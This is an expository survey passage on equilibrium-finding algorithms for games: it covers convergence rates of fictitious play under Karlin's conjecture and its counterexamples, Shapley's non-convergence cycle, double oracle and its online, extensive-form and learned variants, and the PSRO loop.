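Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the gap falls at least as fast as t^(−1/2) in every zero-sum game, up to a constant that depends on the game. Making the gap ten times smaller would then take only a hundred times as many rounds, however many strategies there are. Several results supported the conjecture. Robinson's bound gives t^(−1/2) when both players have two strategies, no-regret methods achieve the same rate, and a continuous-time version of fictitious play converges at rate 1/t. Simulations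 of the discrete version were also consistent with the conjecture.

Daskalakis and Pan refuted the conjecture for the case in which ties may be broken arbitrarily. In their game, each player names one of s options, and the column player pays the row player 1 if they name the same one and nothing otherwise, so the payoff table is the identity matrix. The row player's best response is the option the column player has named most often, and the column player's is the option the row player has named least often. At equilibrium both choose uniformly. If ties are broken in the worst way, the gap falls only as t^(−1/s).

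The three-option case shows how the slowdown happens. Suppose the row player has so far named all three options equally often, the column player has named option 3 most often, and t times the gap is G.

1. The row player names option 3 again and again. The column player shares these rounds between options 1 and 2 until all three of the column player's counts are level, which takes 3G rounds.
2. Every option is now a best response for the row player. Both players restrict themselves to options 1 and 2 and go through a slow run of the two-option game, until the row player's counts are level again. This takes another 6G rounds and adds an amount of order √G to G.

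The players are then back where they started, but with a larger G. Each repetition takes 9G rounds and adds about √G to G, so G grows like t^(2/3) and the gap falls like t^(−1/3). Nesting the three-option run inside the four-option game gives t^(−1/4), and continuing the pattern gives t^(−1/n) for n options.

The construction works only if the players break each tie in a particular way. In the two-option game, for example, they always pick the tied option that makes the next gap largest. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices*, called such play "by no means natural". They showed that on the same table the rate returns to t^(−1/2) if each player has a fixed order of preference among tied strategies. This left open a weaker form of Karlin's conjecture, in which ties follow a fixed rule or never occur.

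### Slow convergence without ties

In the running example, the c-th cycle takes 16c − 8 rounds and raises the largest total by 2, so the total grows more slowly with each cycle. The gap is twice this total divided by t, so convergence would be slower if play could keep returning to the early cycles. This can't happen in rock-paper-scissors itself, because the differences between the totals keep widening. But best responses depend only on those differences. If extra strategies could restore earlier differences, with all the totals higher by the same amount, play would repeat the early cycles and the largest total would keep growing quickly.

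Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, found a game that does this with ten strategies per player. Nine of them form three copies of rock-paper-scissors. In the k-th phase, play stays in one copy for order k² rounds, then moves to the next. Meanwhile, the payoffs between copies adjust the totals of the two inactive copies, so that each is back at an earlier stage of its cycles when its turn comes. The k-th phase raises the largest total by order k. After K phases, the largest total is of order K² and the number of rounds t is of order K³, so the gap is of order 1/K, or t^(−1/3).

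Both players choose the tenth strategy in the first round and never again. Its payoffs give the other nine their starting totals, with small offsets that rule out any later tie. The game therefore refutes the weaker form of the conjecture too, whatever the tie-breaking rule. Wang used a brute-force computer search over a system of equations to find the payoffs that link the copies.

In November 2026, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono proved that the gap can fall more slowly than t^(−1/3) even without ties. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they construct a game with (k + 1)² − 5 strategies per player in which the gap falls exactly at the rate t^(−1/k) and every best response after the first round is unique.

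| k | Strategies per player | Gap after t rounds | Rounds needed for a tenfold smaller gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 | t^(−1/2) | 100 times as many |
| 3 | 11 | t^(−1/3) | 1,000 times as many |
| 4 | 20 | t^(−1/4) | 10,000 times as many |
| 5 | 31 | t^(−1/5) | 100,000 times as many |
| 8 | 76 | t^(−1/8) | 100,000,000 times as many |

So no exponent above zero holds for all zero-sum games. The construction starts from rock-paper-scissors, where every win is worth 1, and repeatedly turns a "parent" game into a larger one on which fictitious play converges more slowly. In the rock-paper-scissors parent, phase q consists of three runs, lasting 3q + 5, 3q + 6 and 3q + 7 rounds, and raises the largest total by 1. The larger game has seven more strategies than its parent, and play in it goes through stages. Stage q runs as follows.

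1. **A segment of the parent game.** The players go through phases q, q + 1, and so on up to 2q − 1 of rock-paper-scissors. This takes a number of rounds of order q² and raises the largest total by q.
2. **The end of the segment.** One added strategy has payoffs that copy those of a leading parent strategy, plus a correction that depends on how much of the segment remains. Its total stays below the largest one until the segment ends, then moves slightly above it, and both players choose it once.
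3. **The reset.** That one round puts the first of six reset strategies in the lead, and the players go through the six in order. The first three push the totals of rock, paper and scissors down, and the other three bring them back up. They stop when the differences between these totals match those at the start of phase q + 1. The reset also takes a number of rounds of order q², and the largest total hardly rises.

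Stage q + 1 thus starts at phase q + 1 of the parent game instead of phase 2q, and its segment overlaps the previous one. After Q stages, the largest total is of order Q² and the number of rounds is of order Q³, so the gap is again of order t^(−1/3).

The hard part is finding fixed payoffs that keep this going forever. Because the game is symmetric, the payoffs that determine how the reset strategies change the parent's totals also determine how the parent strategies change the reset strategies' totals. The same payoffs must therefore restore the right differences after every segment and keep the reset strategies from taking the lead during it. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono write the run lengths and totals as polynomials in q, which reduces the requirements for infinitely many stages to a finite set of equations. They prove that these equations have a solution.

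The larger game also has phases whose lengths follow polynomials, so it can be the parent in the next step. Going from rate t^(−1/k) to t^(−1/(k+1)) adds one strategy that marks the end of a segment and two groups of k + 1 reset strategies. With the three original strategies and one for the first round, a game with rate t^(−1/k) has (k + 1)² − 5 strategies in total. The researchers developed the construction with ChatGPT and Gemini and checked the proof in the proof checker Lean. They also describe a game with seven strategies and rate t^(−1/3), and building on it saves four strategies for every k ≥ 3.

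The known examples are still far from Robinson's upper bound. When each player has 76 strategies, her bound allows a rate as slow as t^(−1/150), while the known example has a rate of t^(−1/8). Without ties, the exponent shrinks like one over the square root of the number of strategies in the examples, but like one over the number itself in Robinson's bound. Nobody knows yet which is closer to the true worst case.

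### Where the square-root rate does hold

Several kinds of game do satisfy Karlin's conjecture, under conditions on ties and on the start.

| Payoff table | Ties | First moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two strategies each | Any rule | Any |
| Positive numbers on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere | A fixed order of preference for each player | Any |
| Generalised rock-paper-scissors | Any rule, the same for both players | The same for both players |

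For diagonal tables, Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono show that play alternates between two kinds of phase. Over each pair of phases, t times the gap rises by at most a constant, and the pair lasts at least as many rounds as the current value of t times the gap. By the same arithmetic as in the running example, t times the gap therefore grows at most in proportion to √t. For the identity matrix, they also prove a lower bound on the gap of order 1/(s√t), so the gap can't shrink faster than t^(−1/2).

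Lazarsfeld and colleagues proved the result for generalised rock-paper-scissors, the family that includes the running example. They show that play has to go round the cycle in order and that t times the gap grows in a regular way as play does so. The proof relies on both players making identical choices throughout, so it doesn't cover players who start differently.

Nobody has given a general description of the games in which the t^(−1/2) rate holds. The slow games have carefully chosen payoffs, and ordinary games may well converge faster. Daskalakis and Pan saw a rate of about t^(−1/2) when they simulated fictitious play on games with random payoffs, but nobody has proved it.

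Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein showed in 2010 that fictitious play can run for a number of rounds exponential in the length of the input before either player chooses any strategy that belongs to an equilibrium. Daskalakis and Pan note that this is compatible with a fast rate of convergence, because playing strategies outside the equilibrium can reduce a player's payoff very little.

### Choosing the step size

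Fictitious play moves the average strategies towards the current best responses by a step of 1/(t + 1) in every game. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (Markakis and Santorinaios, 2026) presents an algorithm that adapts the step to the game. In each round, it finds the best responses as before, then searches the line from the current averages to those responses for the point with the smallest duality gap.

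Without a safeguard, this can get stuck. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, if both players start at rock, the best first step is 2/3, which gives a mix of 1/3 rock and 2/3 paper. Paper and scissors now tie as best responses. If the tie goes to paper, moving further towards paper makes the gap larger, so the best step is zero and the mix stops changing. Markakis and Santorinaios noticed that their program escaped only because rounding errors made the step slightly positive. They therefore require every step to be at least some small δ, and call the method almost greedy fictitious play.

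According to their theorem, the gap falls at a rate of order 1/(κT) after T rounds, until it reaches a floor of order √(δ/κ). The number κ depends on the payoff table and measures how far the best response is ahead of the next-best strategy, relative to the gap. They could not bound κ. The argument also has a weak point, because the paper defines κ as the largest value of this ratio over all pairs of mixes that are not equilibria, but the proof uses it as a lower bound at every pair the algorithm visits. When the two best strategies are nearly tied, the ratio can be tiny, so the theorem doesn't rule out long slow stretches.

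The experiments are more encouraging. On random tables with 50 and with 500 strategies per player, the gap fell roughly as s/T. Each round takes more computation, because finding the step size takes about 50 evaluations, but the extra work is worthwhile when high accuracy matters. With 50 strategies per player, the method reached a gap of 10^(−4) in just over 4 seconds, compared with about 195 seconds for ordinary fictitious play.

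### Shapley's cycle

Robinson's proof uses the zero-sum assumption throughout, and without it the frequencies may never converge. *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (Shapley, 1964) gave the first example, a general-sum game with three strategies per player. Each cell lists the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **1** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **2** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
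| **3** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The row player wants to match the column player's choice, and the column player wants to be one step away from the row player's in a fixed direction. In the only equilibrium, both players choose uniformly at random. If play starts at the profile (1, 1), the column player soon moves to 3, the row player follows, and the column player moves on to 2. Play cycles endlessly through (1, 1), (1, 3), (3, 3), (3, 2), (2, 2) and (2, 1).

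Fictitious play can cycle and still converge, depending on how fast the runs lengthen. In the running example, which also cycles, the c-th cycle takes 16c − 8 of the first 8c² rounds. This share shrinks towards zero, so each new cycle changes the frequencies less than the last. In Shapley's game, each run eventually becomes about 1.466 times as long as the one before, so a full cycle of six runs is nearly ten times as long as the previous cycle and makes up about 90% of all rounds played by its end. The frequencies therefore keep swinging by the same amount and approach a fixed loop that doesn't pass through the equilibrium.

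The players earn more in this cycle than at the equilibrium, where each expects 1/3. In every round of the cycle one player earns 1, and the winning runs alternate between the two, so in the long run each player's average payoff stays between about 0.41 and 0.59.

The failure doesn't depend on the example's exact payoffs. Shapley proved that it occurs in a class of three-strategy games with unequal payoffs, under any tie-breaking rule and with either simultaneous or alternating moves. He thought fictitious play could fail only in games with elements of both coordination and competition. *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* later showed that in general-sum games, fictitious play generally cannot converge in a cyclic pattern to a mixed equilibrium in which both players use more than two strategies.

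Fictitious play is more reliable in small games. Apart from degenerate cases, it converges when one player has two strategies and the other has any number. Moon recounts that Miyasawa proved convergence for two-by-two games in 1961 under one tie-breaking rule, and that Monderer and Sela found a two-by-two game in 1996 in which fictitious play fails to converge under another.

### Potential games

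A potential game has a single function of the strategy profile that changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes strategy. The simplest example is a game in which all players receive the same payoff. Dov Monderer and Shapley proved in 1996 that fictitious play converges in potential games. Berger found a much shorter proof for Brown's original alternating version. It covers nearly all games in which the function rises and falls with the payoff of the player who switches, even if by a different amount.

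Convergence can still take an extremely long time. In *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games* (2023), Panageas, Patris and colleagues build a two-player game in which both players receive the same payoff. The payoffs rise by 1 at each step along a staircase through the payoff table, and from each step, one player can reach the next by changing strategy.

Fictitious play can be slow because players give all past rounds equal weight. Suppose play is on the step with payoff p. One player could gain 1 per round by moving up. But in every round of the previous run, that player's current strategy would have earned p − 1 and the new strategy nothing. Play has to stay on step p until the gains of 1 per round outweigh that advantage, so the run on step p lasts at least p − 1 times as long as the one before. If play starts on the lowest step, the run on step 10 lasts at least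 9! = 362,880 rounds, and a table with six strategies per player is big enough to contain that step. An algorithm that reads the table can pick the cell with the highest payoff, which is an equilibrium because both players want the same thing.

### Three or more players

With more than two players, each one plays a best response to the others' frequencies, treating them as independent mixed strategies. If the frequencies converge, their limit is a Nash equilibrium, but they are not guaranteed to converge, even in zero-sum games. *Fictitious Play Outperforms Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Ganzfried, 2020) tested how close they get to equilibrium in practice.

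He generated games with two to five players and random payoffs between 0 and 1, then ran fictitious play and counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) on each for 10,000 rounds, or 1,000 in the largest games. These are the average values of ε for games with ten strategies per player.

| Players | Fictitious play | CFR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2, zero-sum | 0.0046 | 0.0028 |
| 2, general-sum | 0.0124 | 0.0125 |
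| 3 | 0.056 | 0.060 |
| 4 | 0.067 | 0.083 |
| 5 (1,000 rounds) | 0.043 | 0.064 |

CFR did better than fictitious play in the zero-sum games with five or ten strategies. In every other case, fictitious play did better or the two tied. The error is much larger with three or more players than with two, and it grows with the number of strategies.

If all five players choose uniformly among their ten strategies, which takes no computation, ε is about 0.006, a seventh of what fictitious play achieved. The expected payoff of each strategy is then an average of 10,000 random numbers, so all strategies earn very nearly 0.5 and nobody can gain much by changing. For uniform play with four players, ε is about 0.02, and with three it is about 0.06, the same as for fictitious play. In large random games, both algorithms therefore ended up further from equilibrium than they started. Fictitious play did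 less badly than CFR, but this doesn't show that it is a good way to solve such games.

Ganzfried also tried nine families of structured five-player games, such as congestion games, in which players choose among shared facilities. With payoffs rescaled to between 0 and 1, fictitious play did better in six families and tied in the other three. The average error was 0.00002 in the congestion games, which are potential games, but about 0.02 in the family with randomly drawn, negatively correlated payoffs.

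The starting point also matters. In two-player zero-sum games the gap goes to zero from any start, but in other games different starts can lead to different equilibria or to none. *Fictitious Play with Maximin Initialization* (2022) therefore runs the algorithm from several starting points, which lowered the error in multiplayer games by up to a factor of ten.

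## How does double oracle solve a game without writing it all out?

In the running example, fictitious play takes 20,000 rounds to reach a duality gap of 0.01, while double oracle finds the exact equilibrium in three rounds. Each player starts with a short list of strategies. The algorithm solves the small game that these lists define, then lets each player search the full set of strategies for something better. An "oracle" is any routine that finds a best response, and the algorithm uses one for each player. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) introduced the algorithm to plan routes for a robot that had far too many possible routes to write down.

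### The algorithm on the running example

1. Give each player a list with one or more strategies.
2. Solve the restricted game, in which the players may use only the strategies on their lists. Linear programming does this quickly while the lists are short. Let x and y be the two equilibrium mixes.
3. Find the row player's best response to y and the column player's best response to x, searching all strategies and not only the listed ones.
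4. If neither player gains by switching, stop. Otherwise add the best responses to the lists and return to step 2.

Step 3 also bounds the value of the whole game, which lies between min(Aᵀx) and max(Ay). The difference between them is the duality gap, and a user who needs only an approximate answer can stop once it is small enough.

Suppose both players of the running example start with rock alone. The game treats them alike, so their lists stay identical.

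| Round | Both lists | Equilibrium of the restricted game | Best response | Lower bound | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Rock | Rock | Paper | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Paper | Scissors | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | Nothing gains | 0 | 0 |

In round 2, paper is better than rock whichever of the two the opponent plays, so both players choose paper. Scissors then earns 1 against it. The gap between the bounds stays at 2 and then drops to zero, so the bounds don't have to tighten in every round.

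The algorithm saved no work here, because the equilibrium uses all three strategies. If each player had another thousand strategies, each of which loses 1 to rock, to paper and to scissors, double oracle would still stop in round 3. Against any mix of the original three, a new strategy loses 1 while at least one of the original three earns zero or more, so no new strategy is ever a best response. Even if the algorithm found best responses by checking every strategy, it would read only 6,009 of the 1,006,009 payoffs in the row player's table.

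### Why it ends at an equilibrium

The algorithm stops only when neither player can gain by switching to any strategy in the full game, which is the definition of an equilibrium. It also can't get stuck before then. The mixes x and y are an equilibrium of the restricted game, so no listed strategy earns a player more than their current mix does. If a player can gain, their best response must be a strategy not yet on their list, so every round except the last adds at least one strategy. If each player has s strategies, the two lists start with at least two strategies in total and can't exceed 2s, so the algorithm stops after at most 2s − 1 rounds.

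This argument doesn't depend on which strategies the players start with, so any guess about good starting strategies is safe.

### The robot and the sensors

In the original application, a robot crosses a room to one of several goals while an opponent has placed hidden sensors to watch it. The robot can't detect the sensors, so the two sides in effect choose at the same time. Each step adds to the robot's penalty, and a step within view of a sensor adds more. The robot's pure strategies are paths, and the opponent's are sensor placements.

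McMahan and colleagues divided a map of a hall at Carnegie Mellon University into grids of different sizes. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, found the robot's best response without listing every path. The opponent's oracle tried every placement. For comparison, they also solved the game as one linear program that describes the robot's movement cell by cell.

| Grid | Sensor placements | One linear program | Double oracle | Rounds |
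| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 54 × 45 | 32 | 56.8 s | 1.9 s | 15 |
| 54 × 45 | 328 | 104.2 s | 8.4 s | 47 |
| 94 × 79 | 136 | 2,835.4 s | 10.5 s | 30 |
| 135 × 113 | 32 | 1,266.0 s | 10.2 s | 14 |
| 135 × 113 | 92 | 8,713.0 s | 18.3 s | 30 |
| 269 × 226 | 16 | not run | 39.8 s | 17 |
| 269 × 226 | 32 | not run | 41.1 s | 15 |

The largest speed-up is a factor of 476, but the linear programming software was running low on memory in the three middle rows. The first two rows, with speed-ups of 30 and 12, give a fairer comparison. Double oracle's times also leave out the overhead of calling the linear programming software.

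### Adding rows and columns to a linear program

Double oracle can also be seen as a way to solve the row player's linear program from the section on zero-sum games. That program has one unknown for each row of the payoff table (the probability of playing it) and one constraint for each column. The restricted game is the same program with most of the unknowns fixed at zero and most of the constraints left out. The column player's best response is the omitted constraint that the current solution violates most. The row player's best response is the unknown fixed at zero that would raise the objective fastest if allowed above zero.

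Specialists in linear programming had used both steps for decades, calling them row generation and column generation. The names refer to the rows and columns of the linear program, so here column generation adds *rows* of the payoff table.

McMahan and colleagues began with a one-sided version, based on a method that Benders published in 1962. It adds the robot's paths gradually but includes all of the opponent's sensor placements from the start. That becomes impractical when there are many placements. Two sensors and 100 possible positions give 4,950 placements, and on the finest grid the costs for 32 placements take up about 236 megabytes. The two-sided version was faster on all seven problems.

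### When the lists stay short

Double oracle saves work if the lists stay short and best responses are easy to compute. The robot game meets both conditions. In the example McMahan and colleagues illustrate, the opponent chooses among 32 placements and puts 99% of the probability on four of them. The robot has an enormous number of paths but needs to mix only a few. When a zero-sum game has a unique equilibrium, both players use the same number of strategies in it, so neither uses more than the total available to the player with fewer strategies.

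Recent applications rely on the same two conditions. *Contested Route Planning* (2025) uses double oracle for a game in which one side plans routes and the other blocks them. Both sides have exponentially many strategies, but equilibria on real road networks often use few of them. In *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026), the defence has too many "visibility profiles" to list, so an oracle generates them as needed.

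Without these conditions the method can be slower than solving the whole game at once. In symmetric games with random payoffs, the equilibrium uses about half of the strategies on average. Double oracle then has to solve a long series of linear programs, the last of which contains at least a quarter of the table.

An equilibrium with few strategies doesn't guarantee short lists either. Suppose each player names a whole number from 0 to s − 1. The player with the larger number wins 1, or 2 if the numbers differ by exactly one, and equal numbers tie. In the only equilibrium both players name s − 1. If both start at 0, the best response is 1, because it wins 2 and any larger number wins only 1. The best response to 1 is 2, and so on until the lists include every number.

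### Exponentially many rounds

Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, used this bigger-number game to prove the first exponential lower bounds for double oracle. Taking about s rounds is not a serious problem if the input is the payoff table, but the game's rules can be much shorter than the table. Suppose each player writes a number in binary, one digit at a time, without seeing what the other writes. The game only has to track whether the numbers so far are equal, differ by one or differ by more. With k digits, each player has 2^k strategies, but the number of states is only proportional to k.

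If the players start from random numbers, double oracle takes on the order of 2^k rounds on average. Tie-breaking rules can't reduce this, because the restricted equilibrium and the best responses are unique in every round. Stopping early leaves a large error. Until a list includes the top number, the next number up would beat everything on both lists, so the duality gap is at least 2, with payoffs between −2 and 2.

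This compact description depends on the players not seeing each other's digits. The game is exponentially large when written as a tree, so Zhang and Sandholm constructed another game that is small even as a tree. Chance picks one of k states with equal probability, and both players see it. Each player then chooses 0 or 1, and the winner gets 1 from the loser.

- In state 1, player 2 wins if the choices differ, and player 1 wins if they match.
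- In every other state, player 2 wins only if player 1 chooses 0 and player 2 chooses 1.

Player 1 can win states 2 to k by choosing 1 there, so only state 1 is contested. In an equilibrium, both players choose 1 in states 2 to k and toss a coin in state 1, so each player uses two pure strategies.

A pure strategy is a string of k digits, one per state. Suppose k = 3, player 1 starts with 111, and player 2 starts with 000. The following run is possible if every tie is broken unfavorably.

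| Round | Restricted equilibrium (player 1, player 2) | Player 1 adds | Player 2 adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 111, 000 | 000 | 001 |
| 2 | 111, 001 | 001 | 010 |
| 3 | 111, 010 | 010 | 011 |

In round 2, player 1 loses state 1 and wins the other two. A strategy would win all three if it had a 0 in state 1, as player 2's does, and a 1 wherever player 2's has one. Player 1's only other listed strategy, 000, lacks the 1 in state 3, so switching to it gains nothing and the pair is a restricted equilibrium. Player 1 then adds 001, which wins every state against player 2's round 2 strategy, but player 2 has meanwhile moved to 010, and 001 fails against that. In general, player 2 counts upwards in binary and player 1 stays one step behind. The gap remains 2/k for at least 2^(k−1) rounds, or 524,288 rounds when there are 20 states.

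The run depends on very unlucky choices among tied best responses. In round 1, player 1's best responses also include 011, which beats everything that player 2 has listed or will soon add. If player 1 adds 011 instead, the algorithm finds the equilibrium in round 3. Player 2's additions also gain nothing over the current strategy. Zhang and Sandholm note that the construction fails if players add a strategy only when it gains at least some fixed α > 0.

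Their five lower bounds, each exponential in k, therefore need quite different assumptions. "Worst case" in the table means the proof assumes the option that makes the algorithm slowest.

| Game | Strategies per player in the smallest equilibrium | Starting strategies | Ties | Approximate equilibria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Player 2 guesses player 1's k-digit string | 2^k | Any | Any | Found in about 1/ε rounds |
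| Bigger number, players see nothing | 1 | Random | Never arise | Also slow |
| Bigger number without the bonus, players see the state | 1 | Random | Worst-case best responses | Also slow |
| General-sum tree | 1 | Worst case | Worst-case restricted equilibria | Slow for ε below about 1/k |
| Zero-sum tree with k states | 2 | Worst case | Worst case throughout | Slow for ε below 2/k |

The first two bounds hold no matter how ties are broken. The first is the weaker of the two, because any method has to mix 2^k strategies to reach the exact equilibrium of the guessing game. For zero-sum games written as trees, Zhang and Sandholm left open whether double oracle can take exponentially long without worst-case choices.

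### Better starting lists

Double oracle would handle the bigger-number game much better with a larger random start. With a million numbers, a random list of 1,000 will typically contain one within about 1,000 of the top, and the algorithm can reach the top in about 1,000 more rounds. Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, turned a similar idea into a general algorithm that combines about √s random strategies with a learning rule that tracks recent best responses. It finds an ε-approximate equilibrium of any zero-sum game in time of order √s/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. This running time assumes that a best response takes one step, however many strategies there are.

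They also proved that no algorithm that uses only best responses and individual payoffs can do much better. On some games, any such algorithm needs time of order √s to get within 1/4 of the value. Without a best-response oracle the time is of order s, so the oracle gives a quadratic speed-up. But when there are s = 2^k strategies, √s is 2^(k/2), which is still exponential in k.

Better starting lists can also come from similar games that have already been solved. *CAP-DO* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers a defender who inspects three of 40 targets while an attacker chooses three to attack, so each side has 9,880 strategies. The values and costs of the targets change from game to game. The program learns from solved games which strategies tend to be useful, then proposes 50 per player for each new game. Double oracle starts from these and accepts an answer only if its gap over all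 9,880 strategies is at most 5% of the payoff scale.

The learned lists solved all 150 test games within ten expansions and needed 4.4 best-response computations on average, compared with 9.3 for a hand-written rule for choosing the first 50. With at most three expansions, they solved 91% of the games and the hand-written rule solved 53%. Solving the training games took nearly five minutes, so the method is worthwhile only for someone with many related games to solve.

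### Online Double Oracle

Double oracle gives no guarantee of how well a player does before the algorithm ends, and it needs both players to cooperate in solving each restricted game. *Online Double Oracle* (Dinh, Yang and colleagues, 2021) removes both limitations by combining double oracle with multiplicative weights. Each player runs multiplicative weights on their own list of strategies. After every round, the player finds the best response to the opponent's average play since the list last changed. If this strategy is new, it joins the list, the weights reset to equal, and a new "window" begins.

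The regret bound follows from the one for multiplicative weights. With payoffs between 0 and 1, a window of L rounds with j strategies on the list costs at most √(L ln j / 2) in regret. Strategies outside the list don't add to this, because until the end of the window the best response to the opponent's average play is on the list. If the final list has m strategies, there are at most m windows. Their square roots add up to the most when the windows are equally long, so over T rounds

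regret ≤ √(T m ln m / 2).

When both players use the method and both final lists have m strategies, the duality gap of their average mixes is at most √(2 m ln m / T). The full number of strategies, s, does not appear in this bound.

Online Double Oracle's advantage is that it does less work per round. For a gap of 0.01 with m = 50, its bound requires about 3.9 million rounds, compared with 276,000 for ordinary multiplicative weights on a million strategies. But ordinary multiplicative weights updates a million weights per player in each round, while Online Double Oracle updates at most 50 and computes one best response. The advantage disappears if finding a best response means going through all million strategies.

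Dinh and colleagues argue that m depends on how many strategies the equilibrium uses. Their evidence is a simulation with random payoffs, in which the list stopped growing as they enlarged the full set of strategies. Their claim isn't true in general. In the bigger-number game, the equilibrium uses one strategy per player, but the best response to any mix of numbers up to M is at most M + 1, so the lists still have to grow one number at a time.

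Double oracle's list of strategies stays short if a small set of strategies always earns more than the rest. In *The Hidden Game Problem*, Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025) study games in which every strategy in an unknown set of size r earns more than every strategy outside it, whatever the opponent does. The set might contain the grammatical sentences among all possible strings of words, for example. A best response to any history of play belongs to the set, so a list that grows by best responses can gain at most r strategies. Buzaglo and colleagues use this to bound swap regret, a stricter measure that also counts what a player could have gained by replacing each strategy with another throughout.

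Setting all weights equal each time the list grows throws away what the player has learned. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) instead gives a new strategy the weight it would have had if it had been on the list from the beginning. This takes one calculation, because a strategy's total payoff is the number of rounds times its payoff against the opponent's average mix, the same fact used in the regret argument for zero-sum games. If two listed strategies have weights 2 and 1 and the new strategy's weight is 3, the next mix is 1/3, 1/6, 1/2. Online Double Oracle would have reset all three weights to 1/3.

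This improves the bound on the gap from order √(m ln m / T) to order √(m / T), provided that newly added strategies don't immediately get nearly all of the probability. The bound covers only deviations to strategies the players have already found. In the experiments, the method often worked well only after shrinking the reconstructed weights. Without shrinking, and with imperfect best responses, it did worse than Online Double Oracle's reset in two of the three main test games. The best amount of shrinking varied by game, and the best results come from choosing it after seeing the outcome.

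### Games played in stages

Double oracle has a more basic problem in games with several stages, because a pure strategy fixes a move at every information set, and combining good moves from two strategies takes a third. Suppose player 1 chooses one of two rock-paper-scissors tables, and both players then play at that table. Player 2 needs a move for each table, so they have 3 × 3 = 9 pure strategies. McAleer, Lanier and colleagues (2021), in *XDO*, ran double oracle on this game 150 times from random starts, and it listed all nine in 122 runs. With ten tables, player 2 would have 59,049 pure strategies.

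Their extensive-form double oracle (XDO) lets players recombine moves. At each information set, a player may use any move that some listed strategy makes there. The algorithm solves this restricted game with a method such as counterfactual regret minimization, finds best responses to that solution in the full game and adds their moves. If a player can gain by deviating, that player's best response must contain a move missing from the restricted game. So every round except the last adds at least one move, and there are at most as many rounds as information states (information sets plus the states in which the game has ended).

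In the card game from the section on zero-sum games, a player bets or checks with each of 20 cards. If the opponent also has 20 information sets with two moves each, the players' first strategies include 40 of the game's 80 moves. Even if XDO adds the other 40 one at a time, it stops by round 41. Ordinary double oracle could take up to 2,097,151 rounds, because each player has 2^20 pure strategies.

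McAleer and colleagues tested XDO on Leduc poker, a small benchmark game. XDO got closer to equilibrium in seven rounds than ordinary double oracle did in 150. They also made a version of the game in which every move has an identical copy. There, XDO mostly left out the copies and beat CFR+, which updates every move in every round. XDO's advantage was smaller when it picked at random between equally good moves, because it then added some of the copies.

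A small number of rounds doesn't guarantee little work, because each round includes solving a restricted game. Tang, Dinh and colleagues (2023), in *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games*, analysed a version of XDO that starts with a loose accuracy target and halves it at every expansion. Each halving quadruples the number of learning rounds the regret bound requires, so after k expansions the work includes a factor of 4^k. Since k can be as large as the number of information sets, the total can be exponential in the size of the game. A fixed accuracy target, as in McAleer and colleagues' own pseudocode, avoids this factor.

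Tang and colleagues' periodic double oracle looks for best responses after every c learning rounds instead of waiting for the restricted game to reach a target. Its total work is polynomial in the number of information sets. In their tests on Leduc poker, checking every 50 or 100 rounds worked better than checking every round or every ten. With c = 50, the method was far ahead of XDO and slightly ahead of CFR+ late in the run, and it beat both by a wide margin in the version with duplicated moves. *Sample-Efficient Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) presents a stochastic version that replaces exact learning updates with sampled ones to reduce the work further.

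## What changes when best responses are learned by training?

Double oracle needs an exact best response, which nobody can compute in a video game like StarCraft. Reinforcement learning can produce a good response by having a program play many games against fixed opponents and adjusting it towards whatever earned more. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced double oracle's exact search with this kind of training and called the result policy-space response oracles (PSRO). The loop hardly changes, but the guarantees in the previous section assume exact best responses and exact payoffs, and PSRO only approximates both.

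### Empirical games

In an empirical game, each strategy is a whole trained agent, such as a neural network that plays StarCraft. To play a mixed strategy, a player draws one agent at random before the game and uses it until the end.

Payoffs come from playing the agents against one another and averaging the results. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the result of a single game has a standard deviation of at most 1/2. The standard error of the average is that standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of games, so an estimate with a standard error of 0.01 can take 2,500 games.

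### The PSRO loop

1. Give each player a list with one agent, usually one that moves at random.
2. Simulate games to fill in the payoff table for every profile of listed agents.
3. Apply a meta-solver, which is any rule that turns this table into a mix over each player's agents.
4. For each player, train a new agent. Before every training game, draw the other players' agents from their mixes and keep them fixed while the new agent learns.
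5. Add the new agents to the lists and return to step 2, where only the profiles with a new agent need simulating.

Since the opponents' mixes stay fixed during step 4, the new agent faces an ordinary single-agent learning problem, and any reinforcement learning method will do.

The choice of meta-solver decides which algorithm the loop imitates.

| Opponents in training | Resulting algorithm |
| --- | --- |
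| The current version of the agent in training | Self-play |
| The most recently finished agent | Iterated best response |
| All finished agents with equal weight | Fictitious play |
| An equilibrium of the empirical game (two players) | Double oracle |

In the running example, suppose training is perfect and both lists contain rock and then paper. Fictitious play trains against half rock and half paper, and the best response to that is paper again. Iterated best response and double oracle both train against paper and add scissors. In the next round, iterated best response trains against scissors alone, finds rock and cycles forever, while double oracle reaches the equilibrium and stops.

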